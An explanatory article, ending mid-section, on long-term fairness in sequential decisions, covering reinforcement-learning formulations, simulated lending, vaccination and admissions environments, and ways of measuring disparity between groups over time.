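# Long-term fairness in sequential decisions: reinforcement-learning methods for measuring and reducing disparity over time

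## Why fairness at one moment can fail over time

Long-term fairness research in machine learning studies how repeated decisions, such as loan approvals, school admissions and choices about whom to treat first, affect the gap between groups of people. These decisions change people's circumstances. For example, a loan raises a borrower's credit score if they repay it and lowers it if they default. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* and found that most fairness methods ignore such changes. Researchers usually measure unfairness on one snapshot of data and assume that the population will stay the same, so a rule that looks fair on the snapshot can widen the gap later. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods for choosing actions by their later effects, can account for these changes.

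In the standard example, a bank lends every year to two groups, one with lower credit scores than the other. People with higher scores are more likely to repay, so the bank approves everyone above a cut-off. If it uses the same cut-off for both groups, the group with lower scores gets fewer loans.

### Two definitions of a fair decision

Under demographic parity, groups receive the favourable decision at equal rates:

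P(approved | group 1) = P(approved | group 2)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups. A bank could satisfy it by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, which can easily happen when the bank has little data on one group. Demographic parity can also rule out perfectly accurate lending. Suppose 80 of 100 people in one group would repay, and 50 of 100 in the other. A bank that lent to exactly those people would violate parity, because it would approve 80% of one group and 50% of the other.

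Hardt and colleagues proposed equality of opportunity instead. Here the comparison covers only qualified people, meaning those who would succeed if accepted:

P(approved | would repay, group 1) = P(approved | would repay, group 2)

The perfect lender passes because it approves every applicant in both groups who will repay. But both definitions cover only a single round of decisions, and neither accounts for how the loan affects the borrower.

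### What one round of lending does to a group's scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, added that missing piece with a deliberately small model. The bank makes one round of decisions. Borrowers who repay gain points on their credit score, borrowers who default lose points, and people whom the bank refuses keep the score they had. In their simulations Liu and colleagues set the gain at 75 points and the loss at 150. For a borrower who repays with probability p, the expected change is therefore

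75p − 150(1 − p)

At p = 0.6, the expected change in score is 45 − 60 = −15 points, so the loan lowers this person's expected score even though they will probably repay. The expected change is zero when p = 2/3.

If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, lending is profitable only when the chance of repayment exceeds 80%. Between 67% and 80%, a loan helps the average borrower but loses money for the bank. Below 67%, it hurts both. A fairness constraint that pushes the bank to lend more can therefore help borrowers between 67% and 80%, but it starts to do harm once the bank lends to applicants below 67%.

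Liu and colleagues add up the expected score changes for everyone in a group and classify the total as improvement (the group's average score rises), stagnation (it stays level) or decline (it falls). The same group can have any of these outcomes, as a hypothetical group of 100 people shows. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, twenty have a 70% chance, twenty have a 60% chance and forty have a 40% chance. The bank approves people in order from most to least likely to repay.

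| Share of the group approved | Change in the group's average score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (the most profitable rate) | +10.5 | Improvement |
| 40% | +12 | Improvement, larger than at the most profitable rate |
| 60% | +9 | Improvement, smaller than at the most profitable rate |
| 75% | 0 | Stagnation |
| 90% | −9 | Decline |

Demographic parity can push a bank as far as the bottom row because it requires one approval rate for both groups, and the bank picks the rate that earns most overall. When the disadvantaged group is small, nearly all the profit comes from the other group, so the bank sets the common rate to suit that group. It then fills the quota in the small group with people who are less and less likely to repay. A bank that only maximises profit stops at its own 80% line and never causes a decline in this model, because the model assumes that the bank is pickier than the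 borrower's own interest would require.

Liu and colleagues ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing white and black borrowers. When a default lost the bank four times as much as a repayment earned, demographic parity lowered the black group's average score. Equality of opportunity did not lower it, and gave that group about the same result as maximizing profit with no fairness constraint. When a default lost ten times as much, neither constraint caused a decline, because the bank then lent cautiously to everyone.

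Neither fairness definition is better in general. Liu and colleagues proved that equality of opportunity can also cause a decline by over-lending. It can even lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than a profit-seeker would. This happens when the few high scorers in that group already give it a higher approval rate among repayers than the other group has.

The harm also depends on whether the bank reads the scores correctly. If it systematically underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it lends that group too little, and a constraint that increases lending is more likely to help. This matters in practice because biased measurement is a common reason for wanting a constraint.

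The model's 75 and 150 points are assumptions, not estimates from borrowers' histories. A refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged in the model, although a denied application can slightly lower a real score. The model also covers only one round of lending, on the grounds that the wider economy may outweigh the effect of lending over longer periods. Despite these limits, later work has kept the basic finding. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of predictive models whose use changes the data they predict, treats the lending model as one instance of that problem. It also reports two later studies in which a model trained to be fair became unfair after deployment.

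### The same constraint can narrow or widen the gap

Over many rounds, outcomes depend a good deal on how people respond to decisions. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, tracked the qualification rate, the share of a group that would succeed if accepted. In their model, a person's chance of staying or becoming qualified in the next round depends on whether the institution accepted them.

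Being accepted can make a person more or less likely to qualify next time. A loan may pay for training or equipment that makes the borrower more likely to repay the next one, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect. But an accepted person may also make less effort afterwards, which they call "lack of motivation".

A simplified calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. Suppose that qualified people stay qualified with probability 0.9 after an approval and 0.7 after a refusal, and that unqualified people become qualified with probability 0.4 after an approval and 0.2 after a refusal. If the bank approves 30% of the group each round, at the same rate for qualified and unqualified people, the qualification rate settles at 52%. If a parity rule raises approvals to 50%, still at the same rate for both, it settles at 60%. If the figures for approval and refusal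 are swapped, so that approval leads people to make less effort to qualify, the same rise in approvals lowers the long-run qualification rate from 68% to 60%.

Zhang and colleagues proved a general version for groups whose equally qualified members look alike to the institution but respond differently to its decisions. Demographic parity and equality of opportunity both narrow the long-run gap in qualification or leave it unchanged when the leg-up effect dominates, and widen it or leave it unchanged when lack of motivation dominates. Zhang and colleagues also showed that if two groups would reach the same qualification rate without a constraint, but their equally qualified members have different scores, imposing either constraint makes the rates diverge. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018) had already found in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality* that demographic parity can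 prevent an equality that would have arisen without it, and that where it does bring equality, both groups may settle at a lower level of qualification.

On American credit-score data, Zhang and colleagues found that demographic parity generally led to more equal repayment rates than equality of opportunity did. This seems to be the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found, but Zhang's team measured the gap in repayment rates, while Liu's measured the average score of one group. Their different assumptions about how loans affect borrowers probably matter as much. In the credit simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a loan gives everyone who gets one a leg up, including people who cannot repay it. In the model of Liu and colleagues, a loan helps those who repay and sets back those who default. Zhang and colleagues also studied mixed cases like this, and warn that slight changes in the assumptions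 can reverse the conclusion in those cases.

Choosing between constraints therefore requires knowing how people respond to decisions, which neither study observed. Both started from a static dataset and simulated what came next. The theory does support changing how people respond. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, anything that makes people more likely to become or remain qualified, whether the bank has accepted or refused them, raises the group's long-run qualification rate.

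### Choosing actions for their later effects

The institution in Zhang and colleagues' model maximizes what it earns in each round, within the constraint, without considering later rounds. For the one-round case, Liu and colleagues suggested a different aim, which is to raise the disadvantaged group's average score as far as possible while giving up no more than a fixed amount of profit. Reinforcement learning extends this focus on outcomes to many rounds.

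Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the set-up as an agent that interacts with an environment. Here the agent is the bank and the environment is the population of applicants. The usual mathematical form is a Markov decision process (MDP), with these parts:

- The **state** s is the situation at the moment of decision, such as the applicant's credit score and group. It can also describe the whole population, for instance through the spread of scores in each group.
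- The **action** a is what the bank does: approve or refuse.
- The **transition** probabilities give the chance of each next state. After a loan to the 60% borrower, the score rises by 75 with probability 0.6 and falls by 150 with probability 0.4.
- The **reward** r(s, a) is the immediate payoff, here the bank's profit on the loan.
- The **discount factor** γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts. With γ = 0.9, $100 of profit next year counts as $90 now, and $100 the year after as $81.

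The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the bank, this means the score must capture everything relevant in a borrower's history, which real scores do only roughly.

A **policy** gives the probability of each action in each state, for example "approve everyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying". Following a policy produces a stream of rewards R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on, and their discounted sum is the **return**:

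R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The **value** V(s) of a policy is the expected return when the bank starts in state s and follows the policy throughout. The **action value** Q(s, a) is the expected return when the bank first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The **advantage**, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better it is to take that action once and then follow the policy than to follow the policy throughout (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

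Take an applicant with a 78% chance of repaying, and a bank that earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default. Lending this year has an expected profit of 78 − 88 = −$10, so under the 80% policy the bank refuses. Now add a second and final year. If the applicant repays, the higher score goes with a 90% chance of repaying next time, and the second loan is worth 90 − 40 = $50. After a default the bank refuses, and earns nothing. With γ = 0.9:

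Q(78%, approve) = −10 + 0.9 × 0.78 × 50 = $25.10

Under the existing policy, the bank refuses this person in both years, so the value is zero and the advantage of approving is $25.10. The short-sighted policy therefore leads the bank to reject a profitable applicant. Approval would also benefit the applicant, whose score would rise by 75 points or fall by 150, with an expected change of +25.5.

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) compared lending policies that put different weights on fairness, scoring each on the population it produces. Using lending dynamics adapted from Liu and colleagues, they proved that ignoring fairness, or giving it very little weight, is never the best choice, because some fairer policy does at least as well for both the bank and the worse-off group, and strictly better for one of them. The proof assumes that fairness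 means reducing the burden on the worse-off group, that the bank counts only the profits and losses on loans it makes, and that repayment raises a borrower's later chance of repaying. If fairness means equal burdens instead, the bank may close the gap by refusing more people in the advantaged group, so the result also requires the bank's gains on one group to outweigh its losses on the other.

A lower loss for the bank does not necessarily mean that borrowers are better off. If the loss counts every wrong prediction, including refusals of people who would have repaid, it can fall because borrowers have become less likely to repay and are therefore easier to refuse correctly.

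The transition probabilities in these examples are known, but a real bank has to estimate or discover them. Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a main reason for using reinforcement learning. Classical optimisation needs a full description of how decisions change the population, whereas a reinforcement-learning method can learn from the results of its own actions. Trial and error on real applicants would harm some of them, so researchers mostly train and test in simulated populations.

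Planning further ahead does not make a bank fair, because the reward so far includes only profit. In the same two-year example, a loan to an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying would raise the applicant's score by 7.5 points on average, but its action value for the bank is −50 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 50 = −$18.50. A bank that plans ahead still refuses the loan, and if such applicants are concentrated in one group, that group stays behind. Changing the decision requires adding the disparity between groups, measured over many rounds, to the objective alongside profit.

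## Describing the decision problem for a learning algorithm

Before an algorithm can weigh disparity against profit, someone has to model the situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). The modeler must decide what the state contains, whether people can change groups, whose gains count, what effect a refusal has, and where the transition probabilities come from. These choices matter because two plausible models of the same loan can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it helps the borrower.

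### The state and the groups

The state can describe one person or a whole population. *Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) follows one loan applicant at a time. Its state consists of the applicant's group and the bank's estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay. This keeps the model small, but it assumes that a decision about one person doesn't affect anyone else.

Vaccination breaks that assumption, because a vaccine also protects the people the patient would have infected. *Fair treatment allocations in social networks* (Atwood, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses a state that records the health of everyone in a social network. Each person is susceptible, infected or recovered, so a network of 34 people has 3³⁴, or about 17 quadrillion, possible states.

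Whether a fair policy exists may depend on what the decision-maker can observe. Atwood and colleagues simulated 11 people in a chain, each in contact only with their neighbours, and a health agency with one vaccine. People in the middle face more risk than people at the ends. If the agency must use the vaccine before anyone falls ill, no rule, even a randomised one, gives everyone the same expected number of sick days. If the agency can first see who falls ill, such a rule exists, but it leads to more sick days on average than the most efficient rule.

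Lending simulations usually model changes in a whole population's scores but show the bank only the current applicant's score and group. If the fairness measure depends on earlier decisions, the state must also include a record of them.

Most models treat group membership as fixed. Wen and colleagues need this for their exact method, because it lets them compute each group's average benefit from the people in the group at any step. The assumption is reasonable for race, but not for age bands or employment status. In a network, the groups are also a modelling choice. Atwood and colleagues point out that people who eat lunch together at a workplace may form different communities from those who attend the same meetings.

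A group's share of the applicants can also change without anyone changing groups. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulated applicants who stop applying after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happened to their peers. A bank that measured disparity only among current applicants would miss the people who had stopped applying.

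### The decision-maker's reward and the individual's benefit

The bank's profit on a loan differs from the borrower's gain, so Wen and colleagues use two reward functions. R(s, a) is the decision-maker's reward, and ρ(s, a) is the benefit to the person the decision is about. The algorithm maximises the return from R while keeping the two groups' average ρ within a tolerance of each other. In the loan model, ρ is 1 if the bank offers a loan and 0 if it refuses, so equal averages mean demographic parity over time.

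With this definition every loan counts as a full benefit, even one that lowers the borrower's expected credit score. Defining ρ as the change in the borrower's score would avoid the problem.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, make the same split. Their decision-maker earns nothing from a refusal, gains 1 − c by accepting a qualified person and loses c by accepting an unqualified one. With c = 0.8, acceptance pays on average only when the chance of success is above 80%. The individual's benefit depends on the fairness definition:

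- Under equality of opportunity, it is being accepted, and only qualified people count.
- Under accuracy parity, it is getting the correct decision. A refused applicant who would have defaulted therefore counts as well served.
- Under qualification parity, it is being qualified, whatever the decision.

*Simulating Eutopia*, a 2026 study that built a lending simulator, also uses separate rewards for the lender and for social outcomes. In its experiments, training with a well-designed fairness objective based on social outcomes improved efficiency, equity and inclusivity.

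### What a refusal does to the applicant

In Wen and colleagues' model, unlike Liu and colleagues', being refused a loan can harm the applicant. For example, the applicant may turn to a more expensive lender and have less money to repay later loans.

In their model each applicant has some true probability of repaying, which the bank does not know. The bank's belief about it is a Beta(α, β) distribution, a curve over the values between 0 and 1 with mean α/(α + β). Roughly speaking, α counts repayments and β counts defaults. Each decision changes the state as follows:

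- If the bank lends and the borrower repays, (α, β) becomes (α + 1, β).
- If the bank lends and the borrower defaults, (α, β) becomes (α, β + 1).
- If the bank refuses, (α, β) becomes (α, β + τ), where τ is a penalty of zero or more.

The bank's reward is its expected profit minus a small deduction for risk. In their experiments, Wen and colleagues set τ at 0.1 and the interest rate at about 17.3%. Before the deduction for risk, the bank then breaks even on a borrower with an 85.2% chance of repaying. The table follows a hypothetical applicant who starts just above that break-even point, with α = 6 and β = 1.

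| What has happened | α, β | Estimated chance of repaying | Expected profit on a $100 loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6, 1 | 85.7% | +$0.56 |
| One loan, repaid | 7, 1 | 87.5% | +$2.65 |
| Two loans, both repaid | 8, 1 | 88.9% | +$4.28 |
| One loan, default | 6, 2 | 75.0% | −$12.01 |
| One refusal | 6, 1.1 | 84.5% | −$0.86 |
| Two refusals | 6, 1.2 | 83.3% | −$2.23 |
| Two refusals, then a repaid loan | 7, 1.2 | 85.4% | +$0.15 |

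A single refusal turns this applicant from a slightly profitable customer into an unprofitable one. A bank that looks only at immediate profit will then refuse again, which lowers the estimate further. Even if another policy gave the applicant a loan after two refusals, repaying it would not quite restore the original estimate.

The penalty is largest for people with short records. An applicant with α = 60 and β = 10 also starts at 85.7%, but one refusal lowers that estimate by 0.1 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the applicant in the table. Wen and colleagues gave minority applicants seven earlier loans and majority applicants ten, to reflect the smaller amount of data on minorities. Among applicants with the same estimate, a refusal therefore tends to lower the minority applicant's estimate more.

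### Known, estimated and assumed transitions

A decision-maker that does not know the transition probabilities can estimate them by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state. This requires records that follow the same people over time. Wen and colleagues had no such records, so they chose τ by hand.

Most researchers assume the transitions, and their assumptions conflict. For a borrower with a 60% chance of repaying, a loan in Liu and colleagues' model lowers the score by 15 points on average. In the lending environment of Valdrighi and colleagues, repayment raises the score by one class and default lowers it by one, so the same loan raises it by 0.2 classes on average. In the model of Wen and colleagues, a loan can raise or lower the estimated chance of repaying, but the average change is zero. A policy that lends more to such borrowers would therefore harm them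 in the first model, help them in the second, and only spare them the penalty for refusal in the third.

### The environments used to test later methods

In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), Alexander D'Amour, Hansa Srinivasan and colleagues at Google built simulated environments for lending and attention allocation and released the software. In *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (2022), Yu, Qin and colleagues used these two environments together with the vaccination problem of Atwood and colleagues. Later studies have reused all three.

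In a lending problem, the state is the distribution of credit scores in two groups, one of which starts with lower scores. Applicants arrive one at a time, and the bank approves or refuses each of them. Repaying a loan raises an applicant's score and defaulting lowers it, and applicants can return later. The reward is the change in the bank's cash. Disparity is the difference between the groups' approval rates among applicants who would repay. It can be calculated in a simulation because the data include whether refused applicants would have repaid, which a real bank has no record of.

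**Attention allocation.** An agency divides a fixed number of units of attention, such as inspectors, among several sites. Incidents occur at random at each site, at an average rate that forms part of the state, and each unit can discover one incident. A site's rate rises by a fixed amount d if the site gets no attention, and otherwise falls by d for every unit it gets. The agency gains from incidents it discovers and loses from those it misses. Disparity is the largest difference between any two sites in the share of incidents discovered so far. Yu and colleagues used six units and five sites, then a harder version with ten sites. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses 30 units and five sites, and the speeds at which rates rise and fall vary by site.

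**Vaccination.** The state is the health of everyone in a network. At each step the agency vaccinates one person or nobody. A susceptible person with k infected neighbours catches the disease with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

where q is the chance that one infected neighbour passes it on. With q = 0.5 and two infected neighbours, the risk is 75%. Infected people recover with a fixed probability, and a vaccine makes a susceptible person immune. In the version of Xu and colleagues, immunity can wear off. The reward is the share of people who are not infected.

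Researchers disagree about how to measure disparity in this environment. Yu and colleagues divide the network into two communities and compare the number of vaccinations per new infection. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead measures long-term disparity as the difference in health between the communities. The two measures can give different results because people also benefit when their neighbours get vaccinated.

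Valdrighi and colleagues adapted their recidivism environment from earlier work. The state is a defendant's race, age band and number of earlier offences, and the action is jail or bail. The decision-maker gains 0.1 for granting bail to someone who does not reoffend and loses 0.9 for granting it to someone who does. Disparity is the difference between African-American and white defendants in how often the decision is correct. The state changes only when someone on bail reoffends, which moves that person into a higher category of earlier offences, so jailing everybody would leave the population unchanged. Valdrighi and colleagues stress that the environment does not fully represent the real justice system.

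**School admission.** Valdrighi and colleagues built this environment from the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The state consists of 38 characteristics of an applicant, most of them socioeconomic, and the action is to accept or reject the applicant for a preparatory programme. Accepting someone subtracts 0.5 from the reward (0.4 in the paper's appendix) and adds 1 if the person passes the exam. Having been in the programme or passed the exam raises a person's later chance of passing by 50 percentage points, while growing older lowers it. Disparity is the difference in pass rates between white applicants and Black or brown applicants. It depends heavily on the starting population and the assumed transitions, so the policy has only limited influence on it.

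Several of these environments are semi-synthetic, which means that the starting population comes from real data but the researchers invented the way it changes.

| Model or environment | Taken from data | Set by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Loan model of Wen and colleagues | Initial repayment estimates for each group; minority share of the population | Refusal penalty; weight on risk; number of earlier loans |
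| Lending, version of Valdrighi and colleagues | Spread of scores in each group; repayment rate at each score | Equal group sizes; effect of repayment and default on the score; cost of acceptance |
| Attention allocation | Nothing | Incident rates and how they change; number of sites and units |
| Vaccination | Social contacts among 34 members of a karate club | Infection and recovery probabilities; choice of first patient |
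| Recidivism | Age, earlier offences and reoffending rates of American defendants | Effect of bail and jail; cost of a wrong release |
| School admission | Characteristics and results of 10,000 applicants from São Paulo state | Effect of the programme; ageing rule; cost of a place |

Parameters set by hand can change the problem substantially. On the karate-club network, Atwood and colleagues gave infected people a 50% chance of recovering at each step, while Yu and colleagues used 0.5%. Over 20 steps, an infected person is almost certain to recover in the first version but has only about a 10% chance in the second. Atwood and colleagues also chose the first infected person at random, while Yu and colleagues always chose the best-connected person. Results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

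### One-step rules over many rounds

D'Amour and colleagues used their environments to simulate a decision-maker repeatedly applying a one-step rule. In the attention-allocation environment, the greedy rule gives each unit of attention to the site where it is most likely to discover an incident. This rule discovered the most incidents and was the fairest of those they compared.

That success depended on the number of sites. When Yu and colleagues raised it from five to ten but kept six units, incident rates under the greedy rule grew out of control. The rule tends to concentrate units on one site at a time. With d = 0.1, putting all six units on one site lowers its rate by 0.6, but the rates at the other nine rise by 0.1 each, so the total rises by 0.3. Placing one unit at each of six sites would lower the total by 0.2.

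Simple rules can also unintentionally shift the burden to other people. On the karate-club network, Atwood and colleagues found that vaccinating the best-connected people first cut the expected total of sick days from 58 to about 25. The best-connected people faced the highest risk before the intervention. Afterwards, the worst-off were people with a middling number of connections, who had neither early vaccine access nor the protection of having few contacts.

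In the lending environment, D'Amour and colleagues compared a bank that maximised profit with one that also had to satisfy equality of opportunity in every round. They gave the second bank the true score distributions and repayment probabilities, so bad estimates cannot explain its results. Srinivasan (2020) reports in *ML-fairness-gym* that this bank sometimes used a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group and lent it too much. The group's scores fell, and the gap in credit scores became wider than under the profit-maximising bank, but the group received many more loans. Whether the constraint helped the group therefore depends on whether ρ measures loans or credit scores.

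The same simulations showed that equal approval rates among would-be repayers in every round do not guarantee equal rates overall. Suppose the bank approves 50% of would-be repayers in each group in the first year and 90% in the second. Group 1 has 20 would-be repayers in the first year and 80 in the second, so the bank approves 10 + 72 = 82 of 100. Group 2 has 80 in the first year and 20 in the second, so the bank approves only 40 + 18 = 58 of 100. Per-step disparity is zero in both years, but the groups' approval rates over the two years differ by 24 percentage points.

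## Choosing how to measure disparity over time

In the two-year lending example, the groups had equal approval rates every year and still ended up 24 percentage points apart. Limiting disparity over time therefore requires deciding how to combine many steps into one number. Researchers do this in several ways, and the choice can change whether a policy counts as fair.

The disparity Δₜ is group 1's average benefit minus group 2's at step t. If Δₜ is 0.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.4 over four years, group 1 is ahead for the first two years and group 2 is ahead for the last two.

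| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in any year | largest size of Δₜ | 0.4 |
| Signed sum | 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.4 | 0 |
| Absolute sum | 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Squared sum | 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Signed sum, discounted at γ = 0.9 | 0.4 + 0.18 − 0.162 − 0.292 | 0.126 |
| Final gap | last Δₜ | −0.4 |

This policy is perfectly fair by the signed sum, but the final gap is as large as the initial one, with group 2 now ahead instead of group 1.

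### A limit on every step

The strictest approach is to cap the gap at each step:

|Δₜ| ≤ ω for every t

where ω is the tolerance. Valdrighi and colleagues use this rule, with ω = 0.05 in their experiments. It suits decisions that people face only once. Someone whom a bank refuses this year gains nothing if the bank favours their group three years later.

The rule can be impossible to meet from the start if the benefit is being qualified, because the first gap exists before the decision-maker acts and each decision can affect only later gaps. None of the seven methods that Valdrighi and colleagues compared in their school-admission environment brought the average gap below 0.12.

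Measuring the gap at each step also requires enough people at each step. In the lending simulations, applicants arrive one at a time, so at any step one group has an approval rate of 0% or 100% and the other has no rate at all. In *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Lear and Zhang instead calculate the gap over the most recent 300 steps. This makes the window's length part of the definition of disparity. A longer window gives a steadier estimate but lets the bank offset a bad period with a good one.

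### Adding up the gaps

A cumulative measure allows some unfairness at one step as long as the total stays small. The three common versions are

- signed: Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T
- absolute: |Δ₀| + |Δ₁| + … + |Δ_T|
- squared: Δ₀² + Δ₁² + … + Δ_T²

The signed sum makes sense if the same people stay in the system, because a later advantage can make up for an earlier disadvantage. If new people apply each year, the sum offsets some people's losses with other people's gains.

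Summing absolute or squared gaps prevents this cancelling. Squaring also gives large gaps extra weight, so one gap of 0.4 counts as much as sixteen gaps of 0.1. Four years with a gap of 0.3 each have the same absolute sum as the series in the table (1.2), but a smaller squared sum (0.36 instead of 0.40). A decision-maker who minimises the squared sum will therefore tend to spread disparity out over time.

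Absolute and squared sums also include differences that arise by chance. Suppose a bank decides each application by coin toss, and ten people from each group apply each month. The policy treats the groups identically, but their approval rates will differ by about 0.18 in a typical month. After 100 months the absolute sum is about 18, while the signed sum is usually within about 2 of zero. An absolute or squared measure therefore needs expected rates from a model, or large numbers of applicants at each step.

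Undiscounted sums also depend on the horizon. A steady yearly gap of 0.05 adds up to 0.5 over ten years and 1 over twenty, so a tolerance is meaningless without a stated horizon.

### Comparing the groups' returns

Chi, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, treat each group as having its own Markov decision process. The groups share the same possible states and actions, but may differ in where they start, how they respond to decisions and what rewards they produce. Return parity holds when the two expected returns are close:

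|E[return of group 1] − E[return of group 2]| ≤ ε

where ε is the tolerance. This fits reinforcement learning well, because most of its methods already estimate returns.

If the reward is the benefit to an average group member, the difference in returns is the discounted signed sum Δ₀ + γΔ₁ + γ²Δ₂ + …, which is 0.126 for the series above. Return parity therefore lets opposite advantages at different times cancel, as a signed sum does, and how much they cancel depends on the discount factor. The difference is 0.4 at γ = 0.5 but only 0.014 at γ = 0.99, where group 2's later advantage almost cancels group 1's earlier one.

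The discount factor also changes the scale of the measured disparity. If a bank always approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other, the difference in returns is 1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99. Wen and colleagues avoid this by multiplying each return by 1 − γ, which turns it into a discounted average. The difference is then 0.1 in both cases.

The practical meaning of return parity depends on the reward. Chi and colleagues suggest using user satisfaction as the reward for a recommender system. For predictive policing, where software forecasts where crimes will happen, they suggest the share of predicted incidents that officers discover. If a bank used its profit as the reward, return parity would make the groups equally profitable to the bank, but the groups might not benefit equally.

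Sometimes no policy can satisfy it. Chi and colleagues give an example with two states that nobody can leave. People in the first state earn a fixed reward at every step, whatever the decision-maker does, and people in the second earn nothing. If one group starts in the first state and the other in the second, the gap between their returns is permanent. With a reward of 0.1 per step and γ = 0.9, the returns are 1 and 0.

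Wen and colleagues prove a similar result for their measure, but they also show that a fair policy always exists when the benefit depends only on the action, such as getting a loan. The bank can approve everyone with the same fixed probability, which gives both groups the same average benefit, though this may be a terrible policy for the bank. A fair policy is not guaranteed when the benefit is a higher credit score, because the same loan can affect two people differently.

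Chi and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gap in returns, which depends on how much the groups differ in their rewards, the policies applied to them and the time they spend in each state. When the groups share one reward function and one policy, only differences in the time spent in each state can produce a gap, so Chi and colleagues reduce disparity by training policies that lead the groups through similar states. In *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) use a related causal measure, the gap in well-being over the next H steps.

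### Comparing totals

Xu and colleagues argue that averaging per-step rates can hide serious disparity. In their example, a bank receives applications from a blue group and a red group in two rounds.

| Group | Approved in round 1 | Approved in round 2 | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0 of 1 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 101 (99%) |
| Red | 0 of 100 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 101 (1%) |
| Gap | 0 | 0 | 99/101, or 98 percentage points |

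Every per-step gap is zero, so the signed, absolute and squared sums are also zero, even though almost every blue applicant got a loan and almost no red applicants did.

Suppose the bank instead gives red's one approval to an applicant in round 1. Red's rates become 1 of 100 and 0 of 1, and the per-step gaps become −0.01 and 1. The absolute sum rises from 0 to 1.01, although red applicants have received the same number of loans. A bank that minimises this sum would approve the lone applicant in round 2 over any of the hundred in round 1, because one approval changes red's rate by 100 percentage points in round 2 and by one point in round 1. Xu and colleagues call it temporal discrimination when members of the same group count differently depending on when they apply.

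Their alternative, the long-term benefit rate, adds up first and divides afterwards:

long-term benefit rate = E[S₀ + γS₁ + γ²S₂ + …] / E[D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …]

Here Sₜ is the group's "supply" at step t and Dₜ its "demand". Under demographic parity, supply is the number of approvals and demand is the number of applicants. Under equality of opportunity, both count only applicants who would repay. Disparity is the highest group rate minus the lowest. With a single step, the measure reduces to the ordinary one-round definition.

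Without discounting, the gap is 99/101 whichever red applicant the bank approves. Earlier simulations of lending, vaccination and attention allocation had compared totals this way, but only to evaluate policies. Xu and colleagues made the comparison part of the training objective. This takes extra work because a ratio of two returns is not a return, so standard methods cannot optimise it directly.

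### How far the timing objection goes

The definition includes discounting, which the example leaves out, and discounting makes timing matter again. At γ = 0.9, red's demand is 100 + 0.9 = 100.9. An approval in round 1 gives red a rate of 1/100.9, or 0.99%, and an approval in round 2 gives 0.9/100.9, or 0.89%, so the bank has a slight reason to prefer the earlier applicant. The difference grows with delay, and an approval ten rounds later adds only 35% as much to the group's rate as one today. The long-term benefit rate fully removes temporal discrimination only when γ = 1, which requires a finite horizon.

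The objection also depends on the number of applicants changing from round to round. Xu and colleagues direct it at Wen and colleagues among others, but in the model of Wen and colleagues each person stays for the same number of steps. Suppose a group has 50 members, and the bank approves shares p₀, p₁ and p₂ of them in three years. The long-term benefit rate is

50(p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂) / 50(1 + γ + γ²)

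The 50s cancel, leaving the discounted average that Wen and colleagues use. When everyone is present throughout, the two measures are the same.

Equality of opportunity could bring the problem back, because the number of qualified people can change even if the group's size doesn't. Wen and colleagues avoid this by selecting the people to compare by their state at the start. This leaves out anyone who becomes qualified later, perhaps because of an earlier loan. The objection is strongest for measures like the policing reward that Chi and colleagues suggest, which is already a ratio for each period. Apart from discounting, adding up such ratios gives a quiet week as much weight as a busy one.

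A large gap in totals doesn't prove that the bank discriminated, either. The bank in the example treated everyone who applied in the same round identically. If it refused everyone in round 1 because it had no money to lend, red applicants were unlucky. If it tightened its rules because most of that round's applicants were red, it discriminated, even though the per-step rates are equal. The totals are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires knowing why the bank refused everyone.

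The ratio can also mislead when refused applicants stop applying, as in the simulations of Dankloff and colleagues. Suppose 100 people apply in the first year and the bank approves 20. If all 100 apply again and it approves another 20, the undiscounted rate is 40/200, or 20%. If only 20 apply again and it approves all of them, the rate is 40/120, or 33%. The group receives 40 loans in both cases, but its rate is higher in the second because 80 people stopped applying. Using the size of the whole group as the demand would avoid this.

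### The gap in scores or qualification at the end

All the measures so far can be based on decisions. Others compare the groups' circumstances after the decisions have taken effect:

E[score of group 1 at step T] − E[score of group 2 at step T]

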